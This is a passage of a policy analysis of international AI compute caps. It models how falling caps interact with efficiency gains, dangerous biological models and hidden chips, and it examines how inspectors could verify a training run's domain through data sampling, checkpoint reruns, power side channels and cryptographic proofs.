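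Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. They also describe performance ceilings, levels beyond which better performance is impossible or useless, and show that leaders lose their advantage when they reach one. A cap would have a similar effect, because the leaders would stop at the limit while everyone else approached it. Governments would then have less warning about capabilities near the cap, and defenders could not rely on having much better models than attackers.

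### A dangerous capability that starts below the cap

Pilz and colleagues accept that some dangerous capabilities may appear first in specialised models that need little compute. We can see how a falling cap would handle one by assuming that a biological model becomes dangerous at 10^22 FLOP on the treaty's first day and that this requirement falls at the rate measured for image recognition. Nobody has measured either number for biological models, and we chose 10^22 because it is a hundred times below the cap.

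The law would allow such a model at first, and would forbid it only when the cap had fallen below the requirement. If D0 is the requirement on the first day, this takes

t = ln(C0/D0) / ln(r/g)

years. With a hundredfold gap, a threefold cut and a halving time of 16 months, the answer is about eight years. By then the requirement has halved six times, to 1.56 × 10^20 FLOP, and the cap has fallen to 1.52 × 10^20. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in under three hours. Anyone could lawfully train the dangerous model for eight years, and when the ban finally applied, almost nobody could enforce it.

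The result depends heavily on the assumed starting requirement and rate of efficiency improvement. Each tenfold change in the starting requirement adds or removes about four years, so a capability that needed 10^23 FLOP at the start would become illegal after four years, and one that needed 10^21 after twelve. If efficiency in biology did not improve at all, the cap would reach the 10^22 requirement in a little over four years. If efficiency improved 2.5x a year, the cap would take 25 years to reach the requirement. At 3x or more, the cap would never fall below the requirement, and at 4.1x, the fastest protein comparison, the gap between them would grow from a hundredfold to almost five-hundredfold in five years.

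A faster decline is a poor way to correct a cap that starts too high. To forbid the assumed model within two years, governments would have to divide the cap by about 17 every year, for chatbots and medical imaging as well as biology. A lower starting cap for biological models would forbid it from the first day.

The draft's monitoring line could give some protection in the meantime. If governments lowered it threefold a year, it would stay below the compute assumed necessary to train the dangerous model, which falls more slowly, and inspectors would review every declared run large enough to produce that model. If they left the line at 10^22 FLOP, the compute needed would drop below it almost immediately, and developers could train the model without having to report the run.

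### The practical floor of a cap

Governments can enforce a cap only while breaking it takes more chips than a cheat can hide. The draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s undeclared, and those chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and chips that run at half their rated speed, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. At that pace, the sixteen chips perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in a hundred days. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year drops below that figure after about 22 months. From then on, somebody could break the law within a hundred days on chips that no inspector has a right to see.

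On the first day, the same violation would take about 117 H100s. It would take 39 after one year, 13 after two years, and fewer than two after four years. Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and they are unsure whether governments could find even groups of 1,000. The illustrative cap therefore starts close to the smallest group that governments could expect to find.

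*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: watching declared chips, following new ones out of the factory, and finding chips that were already hidden when the treaty began. Only the last becomes much harder as the cap falls. Inspectors can do the first two under any cap because they track each chip. There is little evidence on how small a site inspectors could find. The estimate that satellites can detect sites of about 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

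Many chips might already be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that researchers could trace much of the remainder and estimates that about a million would still be unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 groups of sixteen. Most of these chips probably have innocent owners, but a treaty with a very low cap would have to account for nearly all of them.

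Searching for violations by their electricity use would become less effective faster than the cap fell. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If the cap also fell threefold each year, the power needed to exceed it in a given time would fall almost fivefold a year.

To verify how people use a few dozen AI chips or fewer, inspectors would also have to check that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. A single such card could perform the 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP from the biological example in about five days. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

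A different decline rate would not postpone this problem. Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP on the first day, ten times the cap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after about four years sixteen H100s could reach it within a hundred days. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. These dates depend on g, the rate at which efficiency improves, and not on how fast the cap falls, so governments can delay them only by slowing algorithmic progress or by lowering the number of chips that people may keep undeclared.

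The cap itself might slow that improvement. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, algorithmic progress depends on the compute developers use for experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find over time. But under a limit on the size of each run, a company could still run many small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past inventions with the compute developers used to find them, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

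It also projects that, if the trend continues, the median invention that needs a non-negligible amount of compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level would then block about half of such inventions, and a falling cap would block more every year. If this cut the yearly gain for language models from 6x to 3x after two years, the effective allowance would stop growing at four times its starting level instead of reaching 32 times that level after five years. The loosest figures in the table are therefore probably too high for any domain where progress depends on very large runs.

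### Three remedies on the same numbers

Governments could lower the cap for every model at the fastest domain's rate, set a separate rate for each domain, or lower the cap only for general-purpose models. The table compares these remedies with the illustrative threefold cut. Its figures are based on assumed efficiency gains of 6x a year for general-purpose models, 1.7x for image models and 8x for Go, and on the invented biological capability that needs 10^22 FLOP on the first day. The two middle columns show how the effective allowance changes over five years.

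| Rule | General-purpose models | Image models | Assumed biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cap, 3x a year | 32 times looser | 18 times tighter | Lawful for eight years |
| One cap, 8x a year | 4 times tighter | 2,400 times tighter | Lawful for three years |
| Own rate for each domain, with a biological cap that starts below 10^22 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Never lawful |
| 6x a year for general-purpose models, fixed 10^24 for all others | Unchanged | 13 times looser | Always lawful |

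**The fastest rate for every domain.** This rule is the safest of the three if officials underestimate how quickly the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, and it would forbid the assumed biological model after three years instead of eight. But the cap would fall to 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP after five years, which sixteen H100s can perform in about half an hour.

The best objection is that a cap this low would forbid much ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for several harmful uses of small AI models with that needed for common commercial and academic uses, including object recognition in self-driving cars, protein structure prediction, transcription of customer calls and spam detection. It concludes that compute limits tight enough to block the harmful uses would significantly disrupt the harmless ones.

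Supporters could exclude Go and use 6x, the rate assumed for general-purpose models, but image models would still face an allowance about 580 times tighter after five years. Exemptions could allow individual projects to go ahead, but the single cap would no longer be simple if nearly every serious project needed an exemption.

Lowering each domain's cap at its own rate would be the most accurate rule if officials knew the right rates. Each domain's allowance would stay constant, and officials could base the starting cap for biology on the evidence of danger. But estimates of efficiency gains from comparisons between protein language models range from none to 4.1x a year. Over five years, the compute needed for a fixed result in biology might stay the same or fall more than a thousandfold, and officials would have no good reason to choose any particular rate within that range.

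Even if the rates were accurate, separate caps would encourage developers to mislabel their models, which is probably the stronger objection. After five years the cap would be 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP for image models and 1.3 × 10^20 for general-purpose models. A company that passed off a chatbot as an image model could train it with almost 600 times the compute the law allows for chatbots, and this advantage would grow by a factor of about 3.6 every year. A strict cap on biological models would instead give developers a reason to describe a protein model as something else.

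If the cap falls only for general-purpose models, officials need just one rate, for the domain with the most evidence. Scientists working on specialised models keep a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which few of them would reach soon. The rule also suits a treaty whose main purpose is to prevent superintelligence.

The best objection to a fixed cap is that a small, dangerous model would remain lawful indefinitely while needing less and less compute to train. The assumed biological capability would need only 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP after five years, less than a thousandth of the cap. Governments that chose this rule would have to rely entirely on other controls in biology, such as limits on sensitive data and screening of DNA orders. The rule would also create the largest gap between categories, since after five years a specialised model could use about 7,800 times more compute than a general-purpose one.

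## Whether inspectors could tell one kind of model from another

Separate thresholds and carve-outs work only if inspectors can tell what kind of model a training run is producing. They can estimate a run's compute from the number of chips and how long they run. A model's domain, meaning the kind of data or task its developer built it for, leaves much less physical evidence. Two networks of the same design and size, one trained on English text and the other on protein sequences, perform almost the same arithmetic on the same chips. To tell them apart, inspectors would probably have to examine the training data or test the trained model.

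### What each kind of evidence shows

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would see the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP before it started. From the code they could calculate the compute, learn the network's design, and find a few clues about its domain. A protein language model needs a vocabulary of only about thirty symbols, mostly for the amino acids, while a chatbot uses tens of thousands of word fragments. Inspectors could use vocabulary size to distinguish a pure protein model from a chatbot, but they couldn't tell from the code how much of a mixed dataset was biological sequences.

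The training data are the most direct evidence of a model's domain. Inspectors could estimate the share that is biological to within about three percentage points, at 95% confidence, by reading 1,000 randomly chosen passages of equal length, however large the dataset was.

Inspectors would also need to know that the developer really trained on the data it showed them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure that establishes this "Proof-of-Training-Data". They argue that such a procedure could verify how much and what kind of data a model was trained on, including whether any came from particular harmful sources. One of their methods relies on the fact that a model briefly fits examples unusually well just after training on them, which helps a verifier detect whether a given example was used.

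Another method is to repeat part of the training. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and redo the training between them. If the declared code and data turn the earlier copy into the later one, the declaration is probably true for that stretch. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, as Yonadav Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), but a small sample can be enough to expose a false declaration. Suppose a tenth of the stretches did not match the declaration and a rerun always exposed a mismatch. Then 29 reruns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and in a run with 1,000 stretches they would use about 3% of the original compute.

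Baker and colleagues would also rerun parts of physics simulations and of programs that analyse possible drug designs, so a scientific computing centre could show that its chips were doing the declared work. But a rerun shows only that the declared data produced the model, so it supports a claim about the model's domain only if somebody has also examined those data.

Inspectors can use checkpoints to test directly what a model has learned. A model that predicts hidden amino acids well has almost certainly trained on proteins, and one that holds a conversation has trained on a great deal of text. Failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage.

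Researchers have made the most progress with measurements of the chips, but these provide the least information about a model's domain. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, the ordinary use of a finished model, and computing unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updated the model's parameters. All seventeen AI models in the experiment were language models, so the result doesn't show whether a protein model would look different. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since the program worked by recognising what training runs have in common.

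Power readings may not even distinguish AI training from other scientific computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari judged that power consumption alone could not separate it from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms. Gargiulo and Kulp did separate training from 25 non-AI programs using faster recordings, but most of these programs were basic operations such as sorting and matrix multiplication, not complete simulations.

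Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that might suit domains better. His program learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. On one chip running one small language-model design, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. But it can't identify the unfamiliar work. When he left idle time out of the reference recordings, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip stood idle.

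With complete recordings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour unless inspectors pooled the readings from chips doing the same job. It is unclear whether the monitor would detect that a training run declared as text was using protein data.

### Three definitions and four cases

Inspectors also need a definition to judge the evidence against. The revoked American order defined its biological category by data ("primarily biological sequence data"), and the European guidelines define general-purpose models partly by output (language, images or video). The draft treaty uses purpose, exempting "application-specific" research that does not advance general cognitive abilities. The table applies the three definitions to four cases.

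| Case | By data | By output | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein language model | Biological | Not general-purpose | Application-specific |
| Language model trained partly on sequences | Depends on the share of sequences | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| Game-playing agent | Not biological | Not general-purpose | Application-specific, unless its methods advance general AI |
| General agent that runs small biological tools | Agent not biological, tools biological | Agent general-purpose, tools not | Agent general-purpose, tools application-specific |

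A protein language model such as ESM C would face a different rule under each definition. It is easy to classify by data, because it learns only from proteins, and that definition leads to a stricter rule. A definition by output groups it with chess programs and leads to no special rule. A definition by purpose places it among the drug-discovery work that the draft treaty encourages, which leads to a more lenient rule.

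The word "primarily" is again the weak point for a language model trained partly on sequences, since adding other text doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Drafters could instead count the compute used on biological data. A transformer uses about the same number of operations for each token, so if proteins made up a seventh of the tokens in a 10^25 FLOP training run, they would account for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, fourteen times the order's biological threshold. Inspectors could calculate this figure from the same random sample of the data. Drafters would still need a rule for models that learn from protein structures, which "sequence data" does not clearly include.

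The game-playing agent is harder to inspect than to classify, because a system that learns by self-play has no dataset to examine beforehand, only the rules of the game and the code that plays it. Under the definition by purpose, inspectors would also have to judge whether its learning method could improve general-purpose systems, which is a question about future research. Scher and colleagues expect such disputes, and their draft suggests placing auditors inside organisations whose projects are difficult to distinguish from restricted research. Scher and Thiergart write that interviews and whistleblowers can help to verify many kinds of claim, including claims about how a developer works. Their accounts are probably the best evidence of purpose, because neither chips nor data show what a developer intends.

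None of the definitions covers a general agent that runs small biological tools. Inspectors would see one large training run on text and perhaps a small run on proteins that fell below the monitoring threshold, and they could classify each correctly. The combined ability appears only when somebody connects the two models. To find it, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning a random sample of a model's answers, but the verifier would need access to users' requests.

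### The incentive to declare the looser category

Whether a developer gains from mislabelling a model depends on the penalty and on the chance of being caught. Let G be the value of the extra compute, P the penalty and p the probability that inspectors detect and prove the falsehood. Lying is a losing bet on average if

p > G / (G + P)

To deter false declarations, inspectors have to catch more than half of them if the penalty equals the gain, or more than a tenth if the penalty is nine times the gain. If the caps fell at different rates, the gain would grow every year, so a penalty that deterred developers in the first year might not deter them in the fifth.

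The choice of definition affects p. An inspector can disprove a false claim that a dataset contains no protein sequences, but a developer who says a model is for drug discovery can defend that claim for years, and a government must prove intent before it can punish the developer. The draft treaty's presumption against unauthorised runs would not help the government, because a developer with a carve-out would hold an authorisation. A treaty with several categories should therefore state that a false description cancels the authorisation.

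Carve-outs reduce the problem because developers have to ask for them, and a developer that doesn't want inspectors to see its data can go without the exemption. A stricter cap for biology would instead give developers a reason to keep their models out of the special category, so inspectors would have to check every large run for biological data, including those of companies with no interest in biology.

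Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with missile factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but a factory that had made them could go on producing longer-range missiles that the treaty allowed. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty let inspectors monitor designated former production sites for thirteen years. They could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. This worked because a missile's size and weight help identify it. Trained protein models and chatbots are both files of numbers, so an inspector has to examine a file's contents or the data behind it to tell which kind it is.

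### The confidentiality problem

The missile inspectors also stayed outside the factories, so the owners kept their production secrets. It would be harder to inspect AI training without exposing developers' secrets. Shavit expected developers to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, and concluded that verifiers would have to work without direct access to the data. The draft treaty instead relies on supervised access, which the developer logs. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and the technical body can refuse a training run if the developer withholds too much.

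A leak of biological data could do more than commercial damage. The draft treaty would give an international staff access to the same hazardous pathogen data that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want to keep inside a secure system. The technical body would also share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing. A government that restricts data on dangerous viruses for fear of misuse is unlikely to show that data to a rival's representatives. The two proposals therefore conflict over the runs whose biological content matters most.

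Most protein language models don't have this difficulty, because they learn mainly from public databases. The developer could name the databases, and inspectors could compare its files with the public copies. The conflict concerns private laboratory measurements and the upper levels of the proposed data controls.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a system called ZKAUDIT that verifies properties of a model's training and data while keeping the weights and the data secret. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such systems can prove that every step of training used data the developer had committed to in advance, and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But they are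 slow, and *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes them as generally impractical. It cites a speed of just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, 1/65 the size of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2.

Liu and Sharma's own method keeps a tamper-evident record of the data and parameters at each training step and occasionally replays a step to check it. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with the method as without it. A verifier who has the finished model but not the training data can still confirm that particular known material stayed out of the training set. Inspectors might use this to check for a listed dataset of concern, but they couldn't use it to measure what share of the data was biological. Liu and Sharma designed the method for checking research claims. It assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a piece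 of software on its own computers, which is risky if the developer is a government.

These methods establish which files a model learned from, but not what those files contain. To find out, both sides could run an agreed program on the data inside protected hardware that executes only code they have approved. Scher and Thiergart describe such hardware but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The data controls proposed for pathogens could also help if the expert committee recorded a digital fingerprint of each dataset when it assigned a level. Inspectors could then check, without opening the files, whether a run had used data of that level.

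### What researchers have tested

Research on verification has focused on the amount of compute. None of the three goals that Scher and Thiergart examine concerns a model's domain. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, three include rerunning declared work, and four include cryptographic proofs of training. They note that governments could shut down a declared facility as a last resort. This would work poorly for rules that treat domains separately, because shutting down a machine that might be training either a protein model or a chatbot stops the training in either case. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

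Choi and colleagues come closest to the question of domain, because they include the kind of training data among the things to verify. But their experiments tested whether verifiers could catch false claims about training, not whether they could sort models into categories. The closest thing to a suitable test set is the older *MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which provides processor and memory readings from 3,430 labelled jobs that ran networks for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule). Ansari reports that, when operators cooperated, programs trained on such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten network designs. But a network's design does not always reveal its domain, because protein models and chatbots often share one.

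A better experiment would train networks of the same design and size on text, proteins, DNA and images, and on mixtures in which proteins made up a tenth, a third or half of the data. Inspectors would classify each run without being told what it was trained on. Some would have only chip measurements, others would also have the code and checkpoints, and others the training data too. The organisers would count both false accusations and misses, and would repeat the test on chips and designs new to the inspectors. The experiment would need only modest compute, since sixteen H100s can train a model the size of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 in about three days. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, as has Kimpson, so other researchers could add recordings of protein models.

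If inspectors could tell protein runs from text runs using chip measurements alone, they could enforce a biological threshold without seeing anyone's data. This is unlikely for networks of the same design, because they perform similar arithmetic. If inspectors needed the data to tell the runs apart, governments would have to agree on who may see biological training data before they could rely on separate thresholds.
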